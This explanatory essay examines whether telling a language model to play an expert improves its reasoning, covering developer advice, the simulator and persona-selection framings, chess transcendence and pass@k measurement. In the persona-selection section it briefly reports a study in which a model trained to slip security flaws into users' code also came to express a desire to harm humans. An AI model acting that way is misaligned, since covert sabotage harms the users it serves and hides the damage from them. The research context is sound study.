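# Role Prompts and Reasoning Ability: Does Asking a Language Model to Play a Scientist Help?

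## What role prompts are and what is in dispute

A role prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be when it answers. For example, a user might ask a model this question from a school physics course: "A 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest, and the collision is elastic. How fast does the lighter cart move afterwards?" The user can send the question alone or add "You are a world-class physicist" before it. The added sentence contains no formula, data or hint for reaching the correct answer, 4 m/s. Many users still believe it improves the answer, and the companies that build the models have sometimes told them so.

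### From prompt to answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, short chunks such as a word or part of a word, and computes how likely each token it knows is to come next. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such rounds. In its guide to prompt design, Google compares the process to "a sophisticated autocompletion tool".

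Each prediction depends on all the text so far. If *q* is the plain question, the model gives a particular answer *a* with some probability P(*a* | *q*). With a role *r* in front, that probability becomes P(*a* | *r*, *q*). A role prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so it can affect the answer only by changing the text from which the model predicts.

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, using a very large body of it. It continues whatever document it is given, so after the cart question it might write a solution, but it might just as easily write a second exercise, because textbook exercises often come in lists. Developers therefore turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it good answers and reward the kinds of answer they want. ChatGPT and Claude run on post-trained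 models, and the developers' advice on roles is about such models.

Such a model receives text in separate messages. The system prompt is written by whoever built the application and comes before anything the user types, while the user prompt is the user's own request. OpenAI, in its guide for programmers, *Prompt engineering*, calls the builder's instructions the developer message, gives them priority over the user's, and compares the two to a function and its arguments. A role can go in either message. A student would type "You are a world-class physicist" above the question, while a company selling a physics tutor would write it once in the system prompt.

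To measure what a role does, a researcher needs a neutral control, the same question with no role. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compares the question alone with prompts that also give a role to the model ("You are a lawyer") or to its audience ("You are talking to a fireman"). But even the question alone is not fully neutral. Zheng and colleagues cite "You are a helpful assistant" as part of ChatGPT's default system prompt, so a user who assigns no role there may still be talking to a model that has one. Post-training also teaches the model to answer as an assistant, with or without that sentence.

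A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For the carts, it would be the equations for momentum and kinetic energy, followed by the algebra. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can build on results it has already written down. Users of earlier models had to ask for a chain of thought, and Anthropic's *Prompt engineering best practices*, a November 2025 blog post, still gives the basic method as adding "Think step-by-step" to the request. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought without being asked, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as better at complex tasks and multi-step planning, but generally slower and more expensive.

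Leading models now reason this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* (November 2026 version), thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise gives developers no setting for turning reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Many popular beliefs about role prompts date from when models answered without reasoning first.

### Three claims that people run together

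When someone reports that a role prompt "works", the report can mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the role changes the style of the answer. A model asked to play the world-class physicist may mention the centre-of-mass frame, use more symbols and skip the easy steps, but still arrive at the same 4 m/s as in the plain answer.

A stronger claim is that the role improves accuracy, meaning that the model answers correctly more often. How often matters because the software usually samples tokens by chance, so the model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets the carts question right in 70 of 100 tries without the role and 85 of 100 with it. If that gap is too large to be luck, the accuracy claim holds for that model and that question.

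The strongest claim is that the role lets the model solve problems it otherwise could not. The invented result above would not support this claim, since a model that succeeds 70 times in 100 could already solve the problem. Evidence for new ability would have to come from problems on which the model fails however a user words the request, within a stated limit on attempts and computing. What that limit should allow depends on the definition of reasoning capability, the set of problems a model can solve under good prompting.

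An early Anthropic page, *Give Claude a role*, made all three claims. The page is undated but was online by May 2024. It promised a tailored tone and better accuracy on mathematics, logic and code. It also recommended roles for pushing Claude "beyond its baseline capabilities" and suggested that they could help it succeed on tasks where it "might have struggled without the role prompt". It is hard to tell whether this meant new ability in the strict sense. "Baseline" could equally mean Claude's score without a role, in which case the phrase only repeats the accuracy claim.

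The examples on that page support a weaker claim than the text around them makes. In one, Anthropic asked Claude to explain why the sky is blue, first as a kindergarten teacher and then as a graduate physics professor. The teacher's answer described tiny gas molecules that bounce the blue light around, while the professor's named Rayleigh scattering and explained that shorter wavelengths scatter more. Both answers gave the same cause, so the example shows a change in style.

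Another example was a riddle: two ducks in front of a duck, two ducks behind a duck, a duck in the middle, how many ducks? Claude without a role answered five. Claude as "a master logic bot" replied that the riddle didn't give enough information to determine the number, which could be anywhere from three to five. Anthropic presented the second reply as the improvement. But three ducks in a line satisfy every condition, and neither reply settled on three, the usual answer. Anthropic also showed only one reply to each prompt, and the same prompt might have produced a different reply on a second try.

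Nobody seriously contests the claim about style. The dispute over accuracy is empirical, and Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, describe the earlier results as mixed. They also ask whether a gain from an expert role is desirable, which measurement alone cannot answer. They argue that a model should ideally show its competence by default, without being told that it is an expert. They do require that an expert role never make the answers worse.

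Under the simulator framing, a language model generates text by imitating whichever author or character the context implies. On this view, a role prompt selects a character, so it could bring out ability the model already has but could not add new ability.

### How common the practice is, and what developers advise

Role prompts are common. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call the expert role "widely used" and report that users took it up shortly after ChatGPT appeared. They cite a popular Reddit post from June 2023 whose guide to writing prompts included "Act as a" followed by a role. Zheng and colleagues observe that commercial systems commonly define a role in the system prompt. Neither group gives figures, and nobody seems to have counted how many prompts or products use roles.

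The three large developers have changed their advice, and Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow. In a 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic told developers they could "dramatically improve" Claude's performance by giving it a role in the system prompt. It said a role would make Claude more accurate in complex work such as legal analysis and financial modelling, give it a suitable tone, and keep it more focused on the task. In the main example, Claude reviewed a software contract and found the terms standard when it had no role, but advised against signing when given the role of general counsel at a large technology company.

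The two prompts in that example differ in more than the role, though. The general counsel prompt also told Claude that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Either addition could have made the review harsher. A fair comparison would have kept both additions and removed only the role.

A copy of the guide from November 2025 still listed "Enhanced accuracy" as a reason to assign a role. That same month, Anthropic's blog post listed role prompting among techniques that were popular with earlier models but had become less necessary. Anthropic wrote that "Heavy-handed role prompting is often unnecessary" and warned against roles such as a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes, because an overly specific role can make the model less helpful. It suggested naming the perspective directly instead, for example by asking for a portfolio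 analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, without telling the model to be a financial adviser.

By November 2026, Anthropic had cut the advice on roles in its main guide to a couple of sentences and a code sample. Anthropic writes there that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that even one sentence "makes a difference". The passage no longer mentions accuracy, although elsewhere in the guide Anthropic credits worked examples with improving it.

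Between September 2025 and June 2026, Google removed "Assign a role" from its list of best practices for prompt design, but kept the entries on clear instructions, examples and context. Google still lists a persona as an optional component of a prompt and notes that it can influence style and tone. Its sample template opens with a persona, such as a maths teacher or an automotive expert. In a separate handbook for users of its office software, Google recommended assigning a role "to encourage creativity", as Android Authority reported.

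OpenAI's early prompting guide advised users to give the chatbot a role, with wording such as "You are an expert …", as part of writing clear instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Prompting* recommended putting the role and tone in the system message. The November 2026 version of its *Prompt engineering* guide suggests starting a developer message with an "Identity" section that describes the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals. For programming work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends defining the model's role as a software engineering agent with clear responsibilities. One sample prompt, written for the older GPT-5, still begins "You are a world class web developer". The prompting advice in *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, but not expert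 roles.

All three companies still have uses for roles, but they put less emphasis on roles making answers more correct, and this change is clearest at Anthropic. The roles they still suggest are often closer to job descriptions than to titles. One of OpenAI's samples, "You are a coding assistant that helps enforce the use of snake case variables", describes a task, while "You are a world-class physicist" describes only how good the model is supposed to be. The companies published no measurements with their old or new advice on roles, so the change is evidence of what developers now think but doesn't settle whether roles improve accuracy.

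### How researchers had studied the question

Academic work on role prompts grew quickly after 2022, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed it before running their own experiments. On 17 October 2024, they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for work since 2021 using the keywords "persona" and "role-play". Of the 170 papers they found, only 9 explicitly used roles to improve performance on a task. They then followed citations from those 9 and found 12 more.

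The 21 papers cover program code, school mathematics, medical exam questions, research ideas and creative writing. Some roles fit the task, such as a doctor for medical questions or a tester for software. Others are odder, such as a devil's advocate, or a coin for a puzzle about coin flips. Some papers added names, ages or levels of education, and most did not separate traits that should matter for the task from those that should not.

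The range of models was much narrower. In 15 of the 21 papers, the researchers tested only OpenAI models, often identifying them just as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5". Each of those names covers a series of versions, so another team could not be sure of testing the same one. With only one company's models tested, a reader also could not tell whether an effect belonged to language models in general or to that company's post-training. Most of the models are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, several steps behind the ones people use now.

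Several papers did not test the model without a role. One of them compared task experts with neutral characters such as a student. If the computer science expert beats the student in such a test, the expert role may have raised the score or the student role may have lowered it, and only a run with no role can show which. Another paper described MetaGPT, a system in which a model produces software by playing product manager, architect and engineer in turn. Any success there might come from dividing the work into stages, which can be done without assigning roles. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also point out that a further paper made an unequal comparison, because a stronger model processed the answers from the role prompts.

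For their own experiments, they chose nine models with public weights, from three families and in several sizes, and gave them 27 tasks whose answers a program can check. Every model also answered every task without a role.

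## The language model as a generator of characters

A base model learns from text written by many people, some much better at physics than others. Professors wrote some of it, but so did students who made mistakes and many forum users who guessed wrong. To predict this text well, the model has to predict the mistakes too, because a confused student's homework usually continues in a confused way. Under the simulator framing, the words before a question are evidence about who is writing. "You are a world-class physicist" makes the text look more like a physicist's, so the answers a physicist would write become more probable.

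### How the idea developed

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described most of this before ChatGPT existed, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They worked with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, when people usually set it a task by showing it several solved examples. They argued that the model learned little from the examples and that a prompt mainly indicates which already learned task the model should carry out.

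Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors". Its probabilities cover every way any person might continue the text, so a vague prompt can produce continuations that seem to come from different people. A good prompt rules out the unwanted ones, and naming a character is a quick way to do this. A prompt that puts a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, for example, brings in a set of assumptions that might otherwise take paragraphs to describe. Reynolds and McDonell called their paper exploratory and presented these ideas mostly as methods for writing prompts.

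The word "simulator" comes from "Simulators", a 2022 online essay by a writer using the name janus. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) credited janus and adopted the vocabulary in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The simulator is the model together with the software that samples from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear in the text. Under this distinction, a model can predict well and still give a wrong answer, because the author it is imitating might have been wrong.

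Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object generates each answer to be consistent with its earlier ones, without fixing on an object at the start. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. On this account, the model likewise never settles on a single character, but the range of characters that fit narrows as the conversation goes on.

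Shanahan and colleagues call role play and simulation metaphors, recommend switching between them, and take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character. They also limit their discussion to base models. Their one remark about ability is that the simulator's capacity is "at least the sum" of the capacities of all the characters it can produce, which sets a minimum for the model but no maximum.

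Other researchers then used this framing to explain role prompts. According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), all possible characters already exist in the model, and a role prompt steers it towards those that suit the task. In that paper, a character includes a style of thinking and writing, a personal situation and even a language, as well as a biography.

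### The assistant as one of the characters

The early texts were about base models, but nearly everyone who writes a role prompt sends it to an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, extended the account to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then draws out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a person who uses Claude is mainly talking to that character. They credit the idea to janus, Shanahan and several others, and they are unsure how completely it explains an assistant's behaviour.

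Their version predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. Researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code when users made ordinary programming requests, and were surprised when it also began to express a desire to harm humans. The prediction accounts for this result because someone who would sabotage a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. The broader change didn't appear when the training requests openly asked for insecure code, since writing it was then only following instructions.

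Marks and colleagues discuss the view that post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model trained on both good and bad code may be able to write good code but still often write bad code, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training makes good code the usual output. They report that this view is common among some AI developers, but that nobody understands well how far it is true. As evidence for it, they cite a finding that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data. As evidence against it, they cite small models that appeared to acquire an ability from scratch when researchers trained them on difficult chess puzzles. They expect the elicitation view to become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

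Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, had already turned the same idea into practical advice in *Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators*, a post that Blockchain News' *Understanding LLMs as Simulators* dates to 7 December 2025. He told users exploring a topic to stop asking a model "What do you think?", because there is no "you" that has spent time forming an opinion. He suggested asking instead which group of people would be good at exploring the topic, and what they would say. A model that has to answer as "you" will, he wrote, adopt a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data. His advice is about getting a range of perspectives. He did not claim that a simulated panel solves more maths problems correctly, and he gave no measurements.

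### The framing as arithmetic

The framing becomes easier to test when written as a formula. Suppose that each answer comes from one of several characters, and that a prompt affects the answer only by changing how likely each character is. Then:

P(correct | prompt) = sum over characters of [ P(character | prompt) × that character's accuracy ]

Suppose a language model can play either a novice who answers 40% of physics questions correctly or an expert who answers 80% correctly. If it is equally likely to play either one without a role prompt, it scores 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. A role prompt that makes it 95% likely to play the expert raises the score to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%.

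Now suppose that post-training has already made the expert 95% likely before the user types anything. A role prompt that raises that probability to 97% brings the score to 78.8%, a gain of 0.8 points. Even a role prompt that makes the expert certain only brings the score to 80%, which is the maximum for any prompt that works only by choosing between these two characters.

The 80% is the model's accuracy when it writes as an expert, and a real expert might do much better. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may have believed the claim, in which case making the character a chemist would not have helped. Similarly, Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Even when playing a knowledgeable assistant, it may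 name France, the 2018 winners, as champions.

The formula also leaves out everything a prompt can do besides choosing a character. A hint about conservation of energy or a request for a chain of thought could help both the novice and the expert. If a role prompt makes the model write a longer solution, some of the gain may come from the extra steps, which a user could also get by asking for them.

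Nobody observes the characters, which is also a problem. A score of 60% could come from an even mix of novice and expert, from one mediocre character, or from a mix of fifty. The formula fits all of these, so a researcher can always find weights that match a result after seeing it. To be useful, the account has to predict which prompts and which models will show a large effect.

### What the account predicts

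This view predicts large effects on base models and small ones on assistants. In the example, the same expert role raises the score by 18 points when the characters start out equally likely, but by less than one point when post-training has already made a capable character likely. Such small effects are also hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, reliably distinguishing 78% from 78.8% would take roughly 40,000 independent answers with the role and as many without it. A study that asks each question both with and without the role needs fewer, but a test of a few hundred questions would still distinguish the two scores only by luck.

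With the same numbers, a role can hurt performance more than it can help. An assistant that starts at 78% can gain at most 2 points from a better character, but it would lose 18 if a role brought the novice back to even odds.

Extravagant praise can also backfire. How likely a character is after the prompt depends on how likely it was before, multiplied by how likely that character's text would be to contain the prompt:

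P(character | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | character) × P(character)

So on this account, the model's response depends on what sort of text would contain the words in the prompt, whether or not the words are true. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, describes the model as simulating every process that could have produced the prompt, each with its own weight. Nardo also discusses prompts that flatter the character absurdly, such as one in which Jane has an IQ of 9000, is perfectly honest and owns a computer of unlimited power. Such sentences come from comic writers and writers of bad science fiction, not from serious scientists describing their colleagues.

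Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts and comic writers are equally likely beforehand, and that comic writers are 20 times as likely to produce the line about Jane. The expert's share then falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the comic writers answer physics questions no better than the novice, the model scores about 42%, below the 60% it scored without praise.

A post-trained model may not react this way. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions, so it could treat the praise as a clumsy request for a careful answer. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, an online commentary on Nardo's post, calls it unclear whether a language model can be made to take the statements in a prompt as ground truth. Anthropic later warned against the role of an expert who never makes mistakes, which fits Nardo's argument, but it gave a different reason.

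### Early evidence from base models

Reynolds and McDonell tested an expert role on French-to-English translation, using two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage and the larger Curie. Their prompt presented a French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They compared it with the prompt format from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper and with a bare format with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one.

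| Prompt, with no solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Names of the languages and a colon | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt scored about 11 and 14 points higher than OpenAI's format. The fairer comparison is with the colon format, which mentions no expert. Against that, the masterful translator was 3 points ahead on Babbage and 0.4 behind on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that in many of the failures with OpenAI's format, GPT-3 had not translated at all, but had written another French sentence or a row of blanks. Both of their own prompts made it obvious that English came next. So the experiment supports their claim that a prompt specifies which task the model should do, but offers little support for the idea that naming a master improves the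 translation. They tested only one task and reported only average scores.

They also wrote a prompt in which a narrator asks an "Expert Generator" how humankind should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. The machine finds the person most qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. GPT-3 supplied the name Elon Musk, and the story went on with the narrator's surprise, since he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. Musk was a famous name that suited such a story, so a prompt that asks for the best expert can still produce the most plausible one instead.

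Better evidence for the simulator framing came in 2021 from Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on program code. OpenAI found that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even though it could write better code. The simulator framing predicts this because careless programmers usually stay careless throughout a file. However, a model that only continued patterns in the text, without representing an author, might do the same.

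TruthfulQA, also from 2021, is a set of questions that people may be tempted to answer with popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA tested several prompts on GPT-3, including one that described an expert, Professor Smith, who was instructed to give only literally true answers or decline to comment. The largest GPT-3 model was truthful more often with this prompt than with the others, but many of its truthful answers conveyed no information because declining to comment counted as truthful. Since the prompt combined a professor with explicit instructions about truth and permission to decline, the result can't show how much the professor role contributed.

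These results are dated because they come from models that received little or none of the post-training that current assistants get. If a language model is a generator of characters, such models should be the most sensitive to who seems to be writing.

### Truthful characters who invent things

In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a critic of the simulator framing asked ChatGPT to review nonexistent films in the voice of fictional characters known for their honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. An honest character should say that he has never heard of the film, so the framing, taken literally, predicts that reply. ChatGPT wrote the reviews anyway, an example of hallucination, which is the confident statement of false or invented information.

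The critic thinks text prediction alone explains this better. People who haven't seen a film rarely post a review to say so, and people rarely ask about films that don't exist. The training text therefore contains many opinions about films and few admissions of ignorance. The critic also asked ChatGPT to compare two imaginary websites and got confident nonsense, perhaps because online comparisons of websites come from people who have visited both.

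Several readers defended the framing in reply. One suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is himself fictional, so it is not much harder to imagine that his world also contains an invented film. Another reader pointed out that asking for a review already implies that the reviewer has seen the film.

The defence is reasonable, but it makes the framing less useful as a guide. Before the experiment, "the character is honest" seemed to predict that ChatGPT would admit ignorance, and the reply about another world came only after it had failed to do so. One of the defenders conceded that such reinterpretation is possible in essentially all cases. He took this as a reason to use the framing for ideas and to spell out what it means whenever the analysis becomes serious.

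The objection matters in practice for expert roles because experts mostly publish on questions they can answer. Their writing therefore contains many confident answers and few instances of "I don't know". A role prompt that makes the model's text resemble an expert's could add that confidence without the knowledge behind it, so the answer would read better but be no more likely to be right.

### How much the character explains

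Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on the question of completeness. At one end, the model has its own goals and only plays the part of the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral engine with no goals of its own, and anything that looks like the pursuit of a goal belongs to the characters. In between, post-training may add a simple mechanism for choosing characters, which could serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users talking, the mechanism might switch to whichever character a particular user found engaging.

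One of their experiments shows why the matter is open. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin toss. On heads, Claude would work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to supply the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, while the base model behind it typically gave about even odds across 50 versions of the test. But the user is speaking at that point, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the result. Either the Assistant's character affects text that it isn't supposed to be writing, or something other than characters explains the difference. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations strongly favour any of the views.

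Small contradictions of a kind people rarely make raise the same doubt. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was true. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining the belief that the Assistant knows arithmetic with the belief that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, which may look like trick questions. They also cite measurements of characters inside the network, but note that the available methods may mainly detect features kept from pre-training.

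The effect of a role prompt on a skill learned in post-training depends on whether the skill belongs to the model in general or to the Assistant in particular. If it belongs to the model, every character can use it, and a physicist role would neither add to it nor take it away. If it belongs to the Assistant, part of it could be lost when the Assistant is asked to be someone else. The formula allows for both, but the persona selection model alone doesn't predict which will occur.

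### A model that outplays its authors

The 80% ceiling in the example depends on the assumption that the model gives each answer as often as its characters would. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed what can happen when this assumption doesn't hold. They trained small language models on records of online chess games by players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next move from only the moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's strength from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty settings.

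The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. This happened only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting of the sampling software. At 1, the software picks each move with the probability the model assigns to it, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues also proved why the temperature setting matters. A perfect imitator of several equally represented players averages their move probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. The same reasoning gives the ceiling of 80%. At a low temperature, the software in effect takes a majority vote. For example, three players might each find the best move half the time and otherwise play a favourite blunder, different for each player.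 The average gives the best move a probability of 50% and each blunder about 17%. Sampling from those probabilities finds the best move half the time, as any of the players would, but taking the most probable move finds it every time.

The vote helps only when the players make different mistakes. If all three favoured the same blunder, that blunder would tie with the best move, and it would win if the players were slightly weaker. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data. Much of the other models' improvement came from a small number of positions, probably the ones that decided games.

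So the expert in the example could score above 80% if the wrong answers vary and the software takes the most probable answer. This gain comes from the sampling and doesn't require a role prompt. On questions where most of the authors share a misconception, taking the most probable answer would make the error more frequent.

The proof also assumes that every player is equally likely to have made any given move. Zhang and colleagues note that if this assumption is false, a model might do better than its sources even without a low temperature. The assumption often fails for ordinary text. Suppose a physicist scores 80% on physics and 40% on law, and a lawyer scores 40% on physics and 80% on law. Each averages 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. A model that writes like the physicist on the physics questions and like the lawyer on the law questions averages 80%.

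In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can exceed its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They trained models on data from simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help models exceed those experts. Denoising corresponds to the vote in the chess experiment, and selection to the physicist and the lawyer. Where selection works well, the subject of a question already points to the right expert. A question about an elastic collision is recognizable as physics even without a physicist in the prompt, which is one more reason to expect little from adding one.

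## How to tell better use of an ability from more ability

If "capability" means everything a model's weights could produce under some prompt, a role prompt can't add to it, because the role prompt is one of those prompts. The claim that role prompts add no capability is then true by definition, and no experiment could test it. The same is true of a hint, a solved example or a request to think step by step.

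Researchers can test the claim by comparing the problems a model solves with and without the role, within the same fixed amount of computation. If the model solves more problems with the role, the role has added capability in a practical sense, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

The simulator framing doesn't rule this out. Suppose only an expert character can solve a problem, and it succeeds in 80% of attempts. If a base model writes as the expert only 1% of the time, 16 attempts without a role have about a 12% chance of including a correct answer. A role prompt that makes the expert 95% likely raises that chance to nearly 100%. The problem seemed too hard for the model and now seems easy, although the model could imitate the expert all along.

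### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have older terms for this difference. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It also argues that researchers who study language models almost always worry about the first case and rarely about the second. People who recommend role prompts have the second case in mind, since they think the plain question fails to bring out what the model knows.

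A model can fail in this way because it can't reply in the form a test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that has this problem but still gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. This works well for questions of grammar, where a researcher can compare the probabilities of two sentences directly. It works less well for a physics problem, where the probability of the right answer depends on the working the model has written first. A role prompt also changes the probabilities, so measuring them doesn't remove the prompt's influence.

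Philosophers often say that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. In a version for language models, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. These conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings.

This excludes prompts that produce a right answer without the model solving the problem. If a user writes "Reply 4 m/s to everything" and then asks the question about the two carts, the model's correct reply isn't evidence that it knows mechanics. Changing the mass of a cart would show this, because the reply would still be 4 m/s. A model that was solving the problem would change its answer when the masses changed and keep it when the user only reworded the question.

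The same analysis separates two ways a prompt can help. It can get the model to attempt the task, or it can make the attempts succeed more often. When GPT-3 wrote more French sentences instead of an English translation, it needed a prompt that would get it to attempt the translation. A current assistant almost always attempts a physics question, so an expert role would have to help by making its answers correct more often.

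### Counting solved problems with pass@k

The usual way to measure which problems a model can solve is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability *p* is unknown in practice, so a researcher has to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 programs from Codex for each of 164 programming problems and ran them against tests. For *n* samples, of which *c* are correct, they used this estimator:

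pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 5, there are 252 selections and 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67. Chen, Tworek and colleagues avoided that shortcut because its estimates are too low on average.

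Their results show how much one attempt can understate what a model can produce. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. For one of the problems they print, a single sample had a 0.5% chance of passing, but at least one of 100 samples would pass about 39% of the time.

A test with two problems, A and B, shows how pass@k separates better use of an ability from more ability. The numbers are invented.

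| Prompt | Solve rate on A | Solve rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Physicist role | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Engineer role | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.77 |

The physicist role triples the average pass@1 but barely changes the average pass@16. Without a role, the model solves problem A within 16 attempts 97% of the time and never solves problem B, however many attempts it gets. The physicist role therefore makes the model better at using an ability it already had. The engineer role hardly affects pass@1, but it makes problem B solvable within 16 attempts. A study that recorded one answer per question would rank the physicist role far ahead and could easily miss the engineer role's effect.

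Most users would still be right to prefer the physicist role, even if it improves only pass@1, because they want one answer. A set of 16 answers that includes a correct one is useful only to someone who can tell which one it is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared having a correct sample with picking one, using a version of Codex with extra training. At least one of 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but when they chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, they solved only 44.5%.

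### The controls a study needs

A higher score with a role has several possible explanations, and most of them have nothing to do with expertise. Each control removes one.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same question with no role | The model would have scored as well anyway, or a poor comparison role pulled the other score down |
| An unrelated role, such as a pastry chef | Any role would have helped, whatever its expertise |
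| Text of equal length that assigns no role | Extra words before the question changed the score by themselves |
| Equal reasoning length | The model did better because it wrote a longer chain of thought |
| Repeated samples of each answer | The difference was luck, or a higher solve rate passed for newly solved problems |

Reasoning length matters for pass@k too, because longer answers take more computation. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts without a role and in 8% with one, but the role doubles the length of its reasoning. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 74% with the role and 56% without it. But the computation for those 16 attempts with the role would be enough for 32 without it, which would have an 81% chance, so at equal computation the role makes the model less likely to solve the problem.

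Testing many roles also makes false positives likely. Zheng and colleagues tried 162, and even if none of them helped, about four would beat the neutral control by luck at the usual 5% significance level. A researcher who picks the best role from such a list has to test it again on new questions.

The sampling temperature can also favour one prompt over the other. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts help only if they differ. If a role makes the model's answers more uniform, a temperature that suits the plain question may be too low for the role prompt. The safest way to compare the prompts is to test each at several temperatures.

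### Guesses and problems that look impossible

On multiple-choice questions, guessing can produce a high pass@k. Picking at random among four options gives a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. A role could therefore raise pass@16 without improving the model's ability, just by making its answers less consistent. If a model always chooses the same wrong option, its pass@16 is 0, but that would rise to 99% if a role made the model choose at random among all four.

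Questions with a numerical answer reduce the problem but don't remove it. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser with 1,024 attempts would hit the right one about 64% of the time. For mathematics, researchers therefore have to read the reasoning as well as check the answer. Programming problems are safer, because nobody passes a good set of tests by guessing.

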